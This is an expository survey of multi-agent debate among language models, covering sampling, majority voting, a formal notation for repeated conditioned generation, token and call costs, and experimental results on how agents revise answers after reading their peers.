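# Multi-agent debate among language models as repeated rounds of generation: formal setup and design choices

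## What multi-agent debate between language models is

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's responses and answer again, usually for a set number of rounds. The models, called agents, are often copies of one model. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), which had circulated as a preprint since May 2023, described one of the first versions. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, counted 14 studies from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, even though its last search ran in July of that year. Most of this work tests debate on general knowledge, mathematics and logic, where researchers can check the answers. Some applies it to medical diagnosis, program code, phishing and fake news.

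The procedure needs no training and no access to a model's inner workings. A program sends text to a model, collects the response and pastes it into the text it sends to the other agents.

### Sampling, temperature and context

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a model that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In their example, which limits the vocabulary to four words, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws an end marker. A model and an opening text, called the prompt, therefore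 define a probability distribution over whole continuations, and a response is a single draw from that distribution.

A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the draws are. The network first gives each token *w* a raw score *u*, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{u_v/\tau}}.$$

At τ = 1 the four words keep the probabilities above. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities. As τ approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable token. Generation then becomes deterministic, so the same model given the same text produces the same string every time.

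Copies of one model can disagree because their responses are sampled. Three copies given the same prompt at an ordinary temperature produce three independent samples from one distribution. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a small difference in the first line of a solution can lead to a different method and a different answer. At a temperature of zero, copies with the same prompt would give identical first responses and have nothing to exchange. The designer would then have to vary the instructions or the models.

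How much copies differ depends on the model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares five samples per question on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Small models gave the same answer all five times on 35–45% of the questions, and frontier models did so on 89–95%. When a frontier model was wrong, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times. Copies of a strong model may therefore start a debate with no disagreement.

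A model's context is the text it works from when it writes a response, and its context window is the most text it can take in at once. Current windows hold tens or hundreds of thousands of words, sometimes more. The context usually begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's task or role. None of this text changes the model's parameters. When an agent "reads" a peer (another agent whose responses it sees), the peer's words are in its context and change the probabilities of what it writes next. If the program leaves those words out of a later context, they no longer directly affect what the agent writes.

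### Majority voting over independent samples

A simpler way to use several responses is to collect them without any exchange and return the most common answer. Researchers call this majority voting, or self-consistency when all the samples come from one model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 chains.

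Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of three independent samples is right with probability 0.7. A majority vote is then right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so voting raises accuracy. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352, and voting lowers accuracy. When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win the vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, provided that the model's wrong answers are spread across the alternatives.

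Wrong answers do not always differ from one another. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) shows that on most hard science problems, taking a vote over 64 samples made small models less accurate than taking a single sample, because their most likely answer was wrong and more samples made it more likely to win the vote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same model with and without a written chain of reasoning, and finds that reasoning makes two independent wrong answers more likely to match. Reasoning also makes wrong answers rarer, so fewer problems remain for a vote to decide.

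A debate's opening responses are the same samples that a vote would use, so a majority vote on them is the standard baseline. If the debate does not beat this baseline, the later rounds have used extra computation without improving the group's answer.

### The procedure of Du and colleagues

In round 0, each agent receives only the question and writes a response, normally some reasoning followed by an answer. In a revision round, the program joins the other agents' responses, adds them to each agent's context and asks for an updated response. The designer chooses how many revision rounds to run, and each one uses the newest responses.

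In the code that Du and colleagues released, each agent keeps its own earlier responses in its context. All agents in a revision round work from the previous round's responses, so no agent gains by writing last. The code counts the opening round, so "two rounds" means round 0 and one revision round.

Du and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a problem about counting the gems in a treasure chest, which holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In round 0, one agent works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly answers 595 gems in all. The other introduces an unnecessary unknown, tries out values and answers 225. After seeing the first agent's solution, it accepts the 140 rubies but counts the emeralds as 2 × 140 − 35 and answers 560. It reaches 595 after a second revision round. The first agent answers 595 in every round,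 even though its context includes a wrong solution in both revision rounds.

Most debates ended like this one, with a single shared answer. Du and colleagues described the models as relatively "agreeable" and suspected that instruction tuning or training on human feedback was the cause. When the models still disagreed at the end, the researchers took the majority answer.

Their main experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2023, with three agents and one revision round. In the arithmetic task, the agents evaluated expressions such as 12+15×21+0−3×27. The second task was GSM8K. The released scripts run 100 problems per task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard errors.

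| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 77.0 ± 4.2 |
| One agent, with reflection | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 4.3 |
| Majority vote, no exchange | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.0 ± 3.9 |
| Debate | 81.8 ± 2.3 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |

Debate scores highest in both columns, but its lead over voting is less certain than its lead over a single agent. On GSM8K, the lead over voting is four points, about the size of the standard errors. On arithmetic, it is almost 13 points in the 2023 preprint, which reports 69.0% for the majority vote, and about 7 points in the published version, which reports 75.0%. Later researchers have questioned how much of the gain over voting remains in other settings. The tasks are also dated. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that frontier models now solve arithmetic reliably in a single pass.

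Unlike voting, debate can produce a correct answer that no agent proposed at first. In one example, three agents asked for 8+14×15+20−3×26 initially answered 236, −214 and 210. After one revision round, all three gave the correct answer, 160, which a vote on their first responses could not have returned. Hand-picked examples cannot show how often this happens, or whether the agents improved because they read each other's responses or because they had a second attempt.

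### Debate before a judge, and reflection by one agent

The word "debate" has an older use in AI safety. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. Two agents see a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the judge's verdict serves as the training signal. After training, an agent can answer directly, without a debate.

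The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this claim as an empirical question and supported it with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who examines a single answer can solve problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. With optimal play, a debate lets the same judge solve any problem in PSPACE, which theorists believe is a far larger class.

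The two kinds of debate differ most plainly in what happens when an agent changes its answer. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob recommends Bali, and Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead, she should have lost, because switching concedes that Bali beat Alaska. In Du and colleagues' procedure, agents exchange answers so that they can switch to better ones. Researchers therefore evaluate judge-oriented debate by whether the judge became more accurate, and multi-agent debate by whether the agents or their combined answer did.

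Judge-oriented debate remains an active field. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Results were mixed when weaker models acted as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. These results are for judges who only read the debate, and they do not carry over to agents that revise their own answers.

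Reflection, in which a single agent reviews its own response and answers again, is the other boundary case. In the table above, it helped on arithmetic and slightly hurt on GSM8K, though both changes are within about one standard error. Reflection is closely related to debate. When the released code finds no other agents, it asks the lone agent to double-check its answer and otherwise runs as before. Each revision round in a debate therefore gives an agent both another attempt and other agents' text, so attributing an improvement to the text requires holding the number of attempts constant.

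### Differing definitions and a common default

Researchers do not agree on what counts as multi-agent debate. Motger and colleagues compare three early definitions. Du and colleagues have the agents arrive at a common final answer. Chan and colleagues, who built the text-grading system ChatEval, do not require consensus. Liang and colleagues have agents argue "tit for tat" while a judge manages the debate and produces the solution, which reintroduces an element of the judge-oriented design.

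For their review, Motger and colleagues counted a procedure as multi-agent debate if two or more AI agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. They excluded reflection by a single agent, one-way feedback, debates with human participants, and pipelines in which agents handle separate subtasks and pass results along. They found 141 studies that met these criteria. Some studies tried several designs, so the review counts 151 distinct approaches.

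In the most common pattern among them, every agent reads every other agent's responses word for word, and these links stay fixed for the whole debate. The agents' memory covers only the current debate, and a vote settles the result. Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers adopted this pattern by convention, without systematic comparison, and that the few studies that test alternatives report real differences in accuracy and cost. Their corpus stops in mid-2025, so the pattern may be less common in newer designs. They also warn that a debate combines roughly a dozen interacting decisions, and that results from different studies are hard to compare when papers leave some of these unstated.

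Anyone who sets up a debate has to decide, or else accept by default:

1. how many agents take part, which model or models they run on, and at what temperature they sample;
2. what each agent's context holds in a revision round: its peers' full responses, summaries or bare answers, and how much of its own earlier text;
3. how the prompt presents the peers' text, for instance as advice to use or as work to criticise;
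4. which agents read which others (the topology), and whether those links change during the debate;
5. whether agents write simultaneously or in turn, and in what order;
6. whether role prompts give agents an expertise, a position to defend or a manner of arguing;
7. how many revision rounds to run, and whether to stop early once the agents agree;
8. whether to combine the last responses into one answer by a vote, a judge or some other rule, or to score each agent's answer separately;
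9. which runs without any exchange to use for comparison, such as a majority vote on round 0 or agents that answer again without seeing their peers.

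## Writing a debate down as repeated conditioned generation

A short notation makes each of these decisions explicit by writing a debate as one repeated operation. For every agent in every round, the program draws a response from a model given some text. The models stay the same throughout the debate, and only the text they are given changes.

### The objects and the two equations

Let *x* be the question, and number the agents *i* = 1, …, *N*. Agent *i* has a role prompt $r_i$, a standing instruction that may be empty or the same for all agents. Its model and sampling settings define a distribution $p_i$ over responses, so $p_i(z \mid c)$ is the probability that agent *i* writes *z* given context *c*. Copies of one model at one temperature share the same distribution. The response of agent *i* in round *t* is $z_i^t$. The set $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains the other agents whose responses agent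 *i* reads.

Two other functions process text outside the models. The context builder *B* arranges the question, the agent's own last response, its peers' last responses and some instructions into one text. The wording of these instructions is a separate design problem. The extractor *a* takes a response *z* and returns the answer *a*(*z*), such as 595 or option C.

In round 0, each agent responds to the question alone:

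$$z_i^0 \sim p_i(\,\cdot \mid r_i,\ x).$$

In each revision round *t* = 1, …, *T*, it responds to what *B* has assembled:

$$z_i^t \sim p_i\Big(\,\cdot \;\Big|\; r_i,\ B\big(x,\ z_i^{t-1},\ (z_j^{t-1})_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)}\big)\Big).$$

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". The role prompt appears in both equations, so changing it changes the opening answers as well as the revisions. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told agents how much to like, trust or follow one another. These instructions were already in place for the first answer, so the researchers had to identify the questions that began with a disagreement separately for each condition.

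The output of the debate is the list of last responses, $(z_1^T, \dots, z_N^T)$. A designer who wants a single answer can add a map *A*, such as a majority vote, and compute $\hat{y} = A(a(z_1^T), \dots, a(z_N^T))$. *Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also separates these stages, with one function that returns the list and another that decides. Its deciding function uses every response since round 0, so *A* can also take earlier rounds as input. *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* (2025) uses no such map and scores a debate by the share of last-round answers that are correct.

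When agents exchange full responses, the extractor affects only the score, not the debate, but it can still distort results. The GSM8K scoring script that Du and colleagues released takes the last number in braces or, if there is none, the last number anywhere in the response. If most agents give no number, the script marks the question as correct. That should almost never happen on arithmetic word problems, but the same code could greatly inflate scores on a task where models often decline to answer.

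### Pseudocode and the number of model calls

The two equations translate directly into a program:

```
input: question x, models m[1..N], role prompts r[1..N],
       peer sets P[1..N], number of revision rounds T

for i = 1 to N:
    z[0][i] = sample(m[i], r[i], x)

for t = 1 to T:
    for i = 1 to N:
        peers   = [ z[t-1][j] for j in P[i] ]
        context = B(x, z[t-1][i], peers)
        z[t][i] = sample(m[i], r[i], context)

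return z[T]        # optional: A(a(z[T][1]), ..., a(z[T][N]))
```

The inner loop handles the agents one at a time, but they revise simultaneously because every context draws on round *t* − 1. The code of Du and colleagues gets the same effect by looking up each peer's message at a fixed position in its conversation. Looking up the peer's latest message instead would change the procedure without raising an error. Agent 2 would read agent 1's new response, agent 3 would read two new responses, and the order of the agents would matter. Keeping the whole array *z*, not only its last row, is useful because the majority-vote baseline requires round 0 and any count of changed answers requires every round.

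Each agent writes once in round 0 and once in each revision round, so a debate with *N* agents and *T* revision rounds takes *N*(*T* + 1) model calls per question. For example, three agents and one revision round need six calls. A debate may take fewer calls if the program stops once the agents agree, as in Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024).

If *B* itself calls a model, those calls add to the total. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) has each agent's model summarise each peer's response when the responses are too long for the context window. This would add *N*(*N* − 1) calls per revision round, so a debate with three agents and two revision rounds would take 21 calls instead of 9. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) has every agent write advice to every other agent before anyone revises. With the paper's four agents and four revision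 rounds, this raises the total from 20 calls to 68, if each piece of advice takes one call.

Calls also grow longer. Suppose every response has *V* tokens and every agent reads all the responses. If contexts hold only the last round, each revision call includes *NV* tokens of earlier responses, for a total of *N*²*TV* over the debate. If contexts keep all earlier responses, each call in round *t* includes *t* times as many tokens, and the total becomes *N*²*VT*(*T* + 1)/2. With three agents and four revision rounds, the totals are 36*V* and 90*V* tokens. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate with terms in *NT*²*V* and *N*²*TV*, which matches a debate where each agent keeps all of its own responses but only the latest ones from its peers.

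### The probability of a whole transcript

Write $Z^t = (z_1^t, \dots, z_N^t)$ for all the responses in round *t*. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual draws gives the probability of the entire transcript:

$$P(Z^0, \dots, Z^T \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i(z_i^0 \mid r_i, x)\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big(z_i^t \;\Big|\; r_i,\ B\big(x, z_i^{t-1}, (z_j^{t-1})_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)}\big)\Big).$$

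Each model call contributes one factor, which is itself a product over tokens, as for any text a language model generates. With greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), every factor is 0 or 1 and each question has only one possible transcript. Shen and colleagues decode greedily and get their initial disagreements by putting three different models in each team.

The product over *i* within a round means that the agents' responses are independent given the previous round, because no response in round *t* appears in the context of another response in round *t*. If agents wrote in turn, the later ones would condition on the earlier ones, and their responses would no longer be independent.

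After the exchange, however, the agents are no longer independent given the question alone. Suppose two agents each independently answer a question correctly with probability 0.6 in round 0, so they disagree with probability 0.48. If they agree, they repeat their answer. If they disagree, each independently ends up right half the time. After one revision round, each agent is still right with probability 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.6, but they agree more often. Both are right with probability 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.48, compared with 0.36 for two independent agents, and both are wrong with probability 0.28 instead of 0.16.

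This matters for any vote on the last round, because the calculation that favors voting assumes the votes are independent. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error of a vote in which *N* agents whose answers have correlation *ρ* count as only *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At the toy example's correlation of 0.5, five agents would count as about 1.7.

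Even in round 0, the agents' answers are independent only for a given question. Across a test set, copies of one model make correlated errors because they are all more likely to fail on the same questions.

The factorisation also shows that a debate is a Markov process, meaning that its future depends on its history only through its present state. This holds because *B* uses no responses older than round *t* − 1. Two debates on the same question that reach identical responses therefore have the same distribution over later rounds. A researcher can also pause a debate, edit one of the latest responses and resume, and the agents will not see the original wording. Estornell and Liu's modifications of debate drop or edit some responses between rounds.

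Longer contexts break the Markov property. In the code of Du and colleagues, every agent keeps its whole conversation, including what its peers wrote in earlier rounds, so editing round 1 still leaves round 0 in its context. Defining the state as the complete conversations makes the process Markov again, but that state grows with every round and never repeats.

A paper can leave it unclear which version its experiments used. In Cui and colleagues' paper, the equation conditions a response on the full debate history, but the pseudocode collects only the other agents' responses from the previous round.

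### How published formulations differ

Several papers use almost the same notation as above. Estornell and Liu write responses as *z*, start at round 0 and extract answers with a function *a*, and *Remember and Reweight* (2026) follows them. *Self-signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning* (2025) specifies a *B* that joins the question, the agent's own last response and the other agents' last responses, in that order. Other papers differ more, and some of the differences change what a study can measure.

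Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, represent the links between agents as a graph. Each agent's update is a function of the question and the last responses of its neighbours, which include the agent itself. This compact formula covers a majority vote on round 0 as the case *T* = 0, but it does not mark which response is the agent's own. In a fully connected team of five copies with the same prompt, all five agents receive the same five responses, so their revisions are five draws from a single distribution. Estornell and Liu make the same point about their own version, in which every agent observes the same input and the results can differ only through randomness and differences between models. An agent's earlier answer then influences its own revision no more than it influences any other agent's. Shuffling the agents' labels between rounds would therefore not change the average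 number of "abandoned" right answers.

Wynn and colleagues avoid this by giving the debate prompt three arguments: the question, the other agents' last responses and the agent's own last response. An agent can then treat its own response differently from its peers', and researchers can test whether it does. The reflection control is also easy to write down, since the researcher leaves the peers' argument empty and keeps the other two. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, the same control is a graph in which each agent's only neighbour is itself. The prompt that Wynn and colleagues print doesn't fully match their equation, because it has a slot for the other agents' responses but none for the agent's own, yet it asks the agent to examine "your solution". The agent's own response must therefore reach it some other way, presumably through the chat history.

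Shen and colleagues make that history explicit by conditioning each agent on the question, a fixed system prompt, the accumulated dialogue history and its peers' responses from the preceding round. Their formulation is the closest of the four to how chat-based code usually works, and the only one without the Markov property.

Bao and colleagues split the procedure into an initialiser and an updater, which can each differ between agents, and one aggregator for the whole group. Separating these parts shows which one an experiment has changed. Their advice step changes only the updater, so they can compare debates with and without advice while keeping the opening prompts and the final vote the same.

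Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, use different agents for the two stages. Models trained as generators write the first answers, and models trained as critics do all the revising. With *N* generators and *M* critics, the call count becomes *N* + *MT*. In the first revision round, a critic has no earlier response of its own, so it can't be said to have changed its answer. Pulici and colleagues can still compare the critics' average accuracy with the generators', and they train the critics to score higher.

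These equations don't specify how strongly $p_i$ depends on the peers' text, so modelling that requires an extra assumption. Cui and colleagues, for instance, multiply an agent's independent distribution by a term that gives more weight to responses in line with its peers', with a strength that depends on the prompt and can be negative. Other papers model the agents' beliefs. Such assumptions are claims about how models behave that an experiment could contradict, whereas the update equations only describe what the program does.

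### Two ways of counting rounds

Papers differ on whether the independent answers form round 0 or round 1. Choi et al., Wynn et al., Liu et al. and Cui et al. count only the rounds in which agents have read earlier output. Shen et al., Bao et al., Pulici et al., the State Delta paper and *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) count the opening answers as the first round. Both groups use the letter *T*, so the notation doesn't show which convention a paper follows.

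"Three rounds" can therefore mean two revisions or three, which for five agents means 15 calls or 20. This ambiguity also shifts plots of accuracy against rounds by one round, so "round 1" may be a baseline without debate in one paper and the result of the first exchange in another. The table converts six reported settings into the notation used here.

| Work | Setting as reported | Label of the independent answers | Revision rounds *T* | Calls, *N*(*T* + 1) |
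|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State Delta Trajectory* | 2 agents, three rounds | Round 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Shen and colleagues | 3 agents, three answer rounds | Round 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Wynn and colleagues | 3 agents, *T* = 2 | Round 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 agents, *T* = 1 | Round 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Choi and colleagues | 5 agents, *T* = 3 | Round 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Bao and colleagues | 4 agents, five response rounds | Round 1 | 4 | 20, before advice |

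It is unclear how many revision rounds the original experiments used. Du and colleagues report using three agents with "two rounds of debates", which could mean either one revision round or two. The released script that generates their GSM8K debates runs one revision round, but the script that scores them opens a file whose name indicates three rounds, which would mean an initial answer and two revisions. Stating the number of revision rounds and the number of calls per question prevents this ambiguity.

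### The treasure-chest problem in this notation

The treasure-chest problem has *N* = 2 and *T* = 2, so it takes six calls. Du and colleagues label its rounds 1 to 3. Agent 1 is the agent that starts with the wrong answer. The correct total is 595.

| Round | $a(z_1^t)$ | $a(z_2^t)$ | Mean individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 595 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 560 | 595 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 595 | 595 | 1 |

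A vote taken in any round before the last would be a tie. The voting function in the released code breaks ties by choosing the answer that comes first in the list, so it would return 225, then 560, then 595. If the agents were listed in the opposite order, it would return 595 in every round.

The 560 in round 1 is the most informative entry because it shows that agent 1 did more than choose between its own earlier answer, 225, and agent 2's, 595. Its context held both worked solutions. Agent 1's solution had set the number of emeralds at 2(*x* − 35) for *x* rubies. The revision takes the 140 rubies from agent 2's solution and restates agent 1's old rule as "twice the number of rubies minus 35", which leads to 560.

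The restated rule also differs from the original. Putting 140 rubies into 2(*x* − 35) gives 210 emeralds and a total of 525, so 560 follows from neither solution. It comes from new reasoning that combines a correct number from one response with a garbled formula from the other. The same mechanism allows a debate to reach a right answer that no agent proposed, and a model of debate that only counts how many agents hold each answer leaves this mechanism out.

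Agent 1's revision also attributes both solutions, including its own, to "other agents". Agent 2's revision agrees with "the second agent" about the 595 gems, although the only peer response it had received gave 225. Even with only two agents, the models evidently mixed up which agent wrote which response, although the program keeps a record of this.

The published transcript is a single draw from the distribution over transcripts. Given the same round-1 context, agent 1 might instead have switched directly to 595 or stayed at 225. A researcher could estimate how likely each outcome was by sampling agent 1's response many times from that context.

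## Building what each agent reads from its peers' responses

How likely each of those outcomes is depends on the context, which the designer controls through the context builder *B*. For a five-agent debate, *B* might produce something like this, where the angle brackets mark the parts that designers vary:

```
<question and answer options>
Your previous answer: <bare answer, or full response>
Answers from the other agents:
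  Agent 1: <answer>
  ...
  Agent 4: <answer>
Reasoning from the other agents:
  Agent 1: <full text, or a summary, or nothing>
  ...
<instruction to answer again>
```

Of the 151 published debate approaches that Motger and colleagues counted, 86.1% pass on peers' messages word for word and 10.6% pass on summaries. All but one exchange natural language. Each alternative has therefore been tested in only a few experiments or in none.

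### The question, the agent's own response and earlier rounds

A program that builds a fresh context every round has to include the question, but one that keeps the whole conversation can leave it out. Du and colleagues' arithmetic prompt contains the peers' responses and a request for "an updated answer" but doesn't repeat the expression, while their GSM8K prompt adds a reminder that begins "The original math problem is". Repeating the question adds a few dozen tokens and puts it close to where the agent starts writing. That may help, because Du and colleagues noticed that in long debates the models mostly attended to the most recent text. Estornell and Liu also put the question after the peers' responses.

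The prompt can also include the agent's own last response, which *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats as optional in its definition of debate. An agent that sees its last response can defend or repair it; otherwise, it makes a fresh attempt with its peers' responses as reference material.

An agent can also be shown only part of its own previous response. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its previous answer but not its previous reasoning. When the context also includes the peers' reasoning, the agent reads four arguments from its peers but none of its own, so it has to work out the case for its answer again from scratch. This probably makes peers more persuasive than in the setup of Du and colleagues, where the agent's full earlier response stays in the conversation.

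Keeping every earlier round lets an agent see that a peer has changed its answer, or that someone has already refuted an argument, but it also keeps abandoned mistakes in view. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of debate on legal questions, limits each agent to the two most recent turns to reduce "context dilution", though it does not test the limit separately. Estornell and Liu instead use a program to select a few responses from all rounds so far, and they report that this works better than selecting from the latest round alone.

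### What a revision round costs in tokens

If every agent reads all *N* responses from the previous round, each *L* tokens long, the agents together read *N* × *N* × *L* tokens per revision round. Five agents with 400-token responses read 5 × 5 × 400 = 10,000 tokens, not counting instructions and the question, but write only 2,000. Ten agents would read 40,000.

The table applies this arithmetic to other contexts, assuming five agents, 400-token responses and summaries, and 10 tokens for a bare answer with its label.

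| What each agent reads | Tokens the agents read | Tokens a summariser reads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own response and four peers' responses | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Own response and two peers' responses | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Own response and one summary shared by all | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Own response and a separate summary of its four peers | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Own response and four peers' bare answers | 2,200 | 0 | 2,200 |
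| Own bare answer and four peers' bare answers | 250 | 0 | 250 |

Summaries save tokens only if the agents share them. Writing a separate summary for each agent uses more tokens than passing on the full text, because the summariser has to read everything that the agents no longer do. Separate summaries still shorten each agent's context, which helps if the context window is the limit. Having each agent read fewer peers also saves tokens, whether the program filters the responses or uses a sparser topology. Running fewer agents saves tokens too. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports that debates with more than two agents were about as accurate as debates with two but used many more tokens.

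Reading can also leave less room for thinking. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives each agent a fixed budget of *W* tokens, from which it subtracts *q* for the question, *c* for fixed overhead and *m* for each of the *n* − 1 messages from peers. The agent has

$$g(n) = W - q - c - (n-1)m$$

tokens left for its own reasoning. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, 400 for the question and overhead, and four messages of 400, a debating agent can write 2,000 tokens and an agent working alone can write 3,600. If longer reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, a majority vote without any exchange is at least as accurate as debate, unless the peers' text raises the accuracy an agent could reach with unlimited reasoning.

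The proof assumes that reading and writing draw on the same budget. An agent with a large context window and no limit on cost loses nothing by reading. But anyone who pays by the token faces a similar trade-off, and has to ask whether peers' text gives an agent anything it could not have worked out by thinking longer.

### No peers, answers alone, or answers with reasoning

Hao and colleagues tested this by giving the same agents three different contexts. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the researchers had complete data for 1,040 of them, giving 5,200 agent–question pairs.

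Every pair then went through three revision calls, all starting from the same round-0 answer. The first context held only the question and the agent's own previous answer. The second added the four peers' answers, and the third also added the peers' reasoning. All three ended with the same instruction to reconsider. Questions on which the agents already agreed kept their round-0 answers.

| Context | Answers changed (disputed questions) | Mean individual accuracy (disputed questions) | Majority vote (all questions) | Tokens per question |
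|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 only | – | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| No peers | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

More than a third of the answers changed even when the agents saw no answers from peers. Of the 2,436 answers that changed when agents saw their peers' answers, 55.1% also changed without them, though not always to the same option. Attributing every change in a debate to peers would therefore greatly overstate their influence.

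To isolate that influence, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 pairs that kept their answer in the no-peer condition. When shown only their peers' answers, 960 of these (29.30%) switched to an answer a peer had given. These switches included 349 corrections, 295 subversions and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. Another 487 pairs kept their answer when shown only answers but switched when they could also read the reasoning. These split into 146 corrections, 166 subversions and 175 moves between wrong answers, so the additional switches did not improve accuracy on balance.

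The effect of reading peers' reasoning depended heavily on how many peers shared an agent's answer. Among agents with a right answer that no peer shared, 68.4% switched to a wrong answer after seeing only their peers' answers, and 95.9% did so after reading the reasoning. When three of the four peers shared the right answer, the rates were 6.3% and 6.5%. Reasoning also led more agents to correct a wrong answer that no peer shared. When at least one peer was right, 60.1% of these agents corrected themselves after seeing only answers, and 75.8% did so after reading the reasoning.

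Full reasoning gave the highest individual accuracy, but the majority vote was no more accurate than when agents reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, it changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in majority-vote accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. Individual accuracy can rise without improving the vote. For example, if three of five agents are right and the other two switch to the right answer, individual accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 100%, but the majority was already right.

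Hao and colleagues put the increase in token use from full reasoning at 57%, averaged over all questions. That average understates the effect of the exchange itself, because almost four-fifths of the questions never entered a revision round. On the disputed questions alone, revision used about 4,600 extra tokens per question without peers, 4,800 with peers' answers and 16,600 with their reasoning, which is about 3.6 times as many as without peers.

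The team also tested bare answers under more controlled conditions. They took 250 agents that had stuck to a wrong answer and constructed four peers' answers for each. Accuracy after revision was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Evidently, the number of correct peers strongly affects revision even when agents see only bare answers. But in the real debates, 49.2% of the agents that stuck to a wrong answer had no correct peer to learn from.

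Some of the measured adoption is probably noise. Even at temperature zero, three identical opening calls on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, produced different answers in 22.4% of response pairs. The 29.30% figure relies on a single no-peer call, and an agent that kept its answer in that call might have changed it in another.

The final instruction in the context also affects how often agents change their answers. On the same 198 questions, agents without peers changed 8.8% of their answers when the prompt told them to answer again, and 16.7% when it told them to reconsider. An experimenter comparing two contexts should therefore keep the final instruction identical. Hao and colleagues also tried telling agents to change only for a concrete reason, which reduced both corrections and subversions and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

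Debate can also do worse than isolated revision. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3% on GSM-Hard, a hard arithmetic set, when agents revised in isolation, and 20.7% when they debated. A single attempt scored 24.7%. The debates used more than twice as many tokens as the isolated revisions.

### Newer models and misleading reasoning

Hao and colleagues repeated the three conditions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a December 2025 version of Qwen3-Plus. Copies of the same model gave different answers less often, on 141 and 337 of the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions respectively. If only disputed questions go to a revision round, revision could raise DeepSeek-V4-Flash's majority-vote accuracy by at most 2.9 points, even if every disputed question ended up answered correctly.

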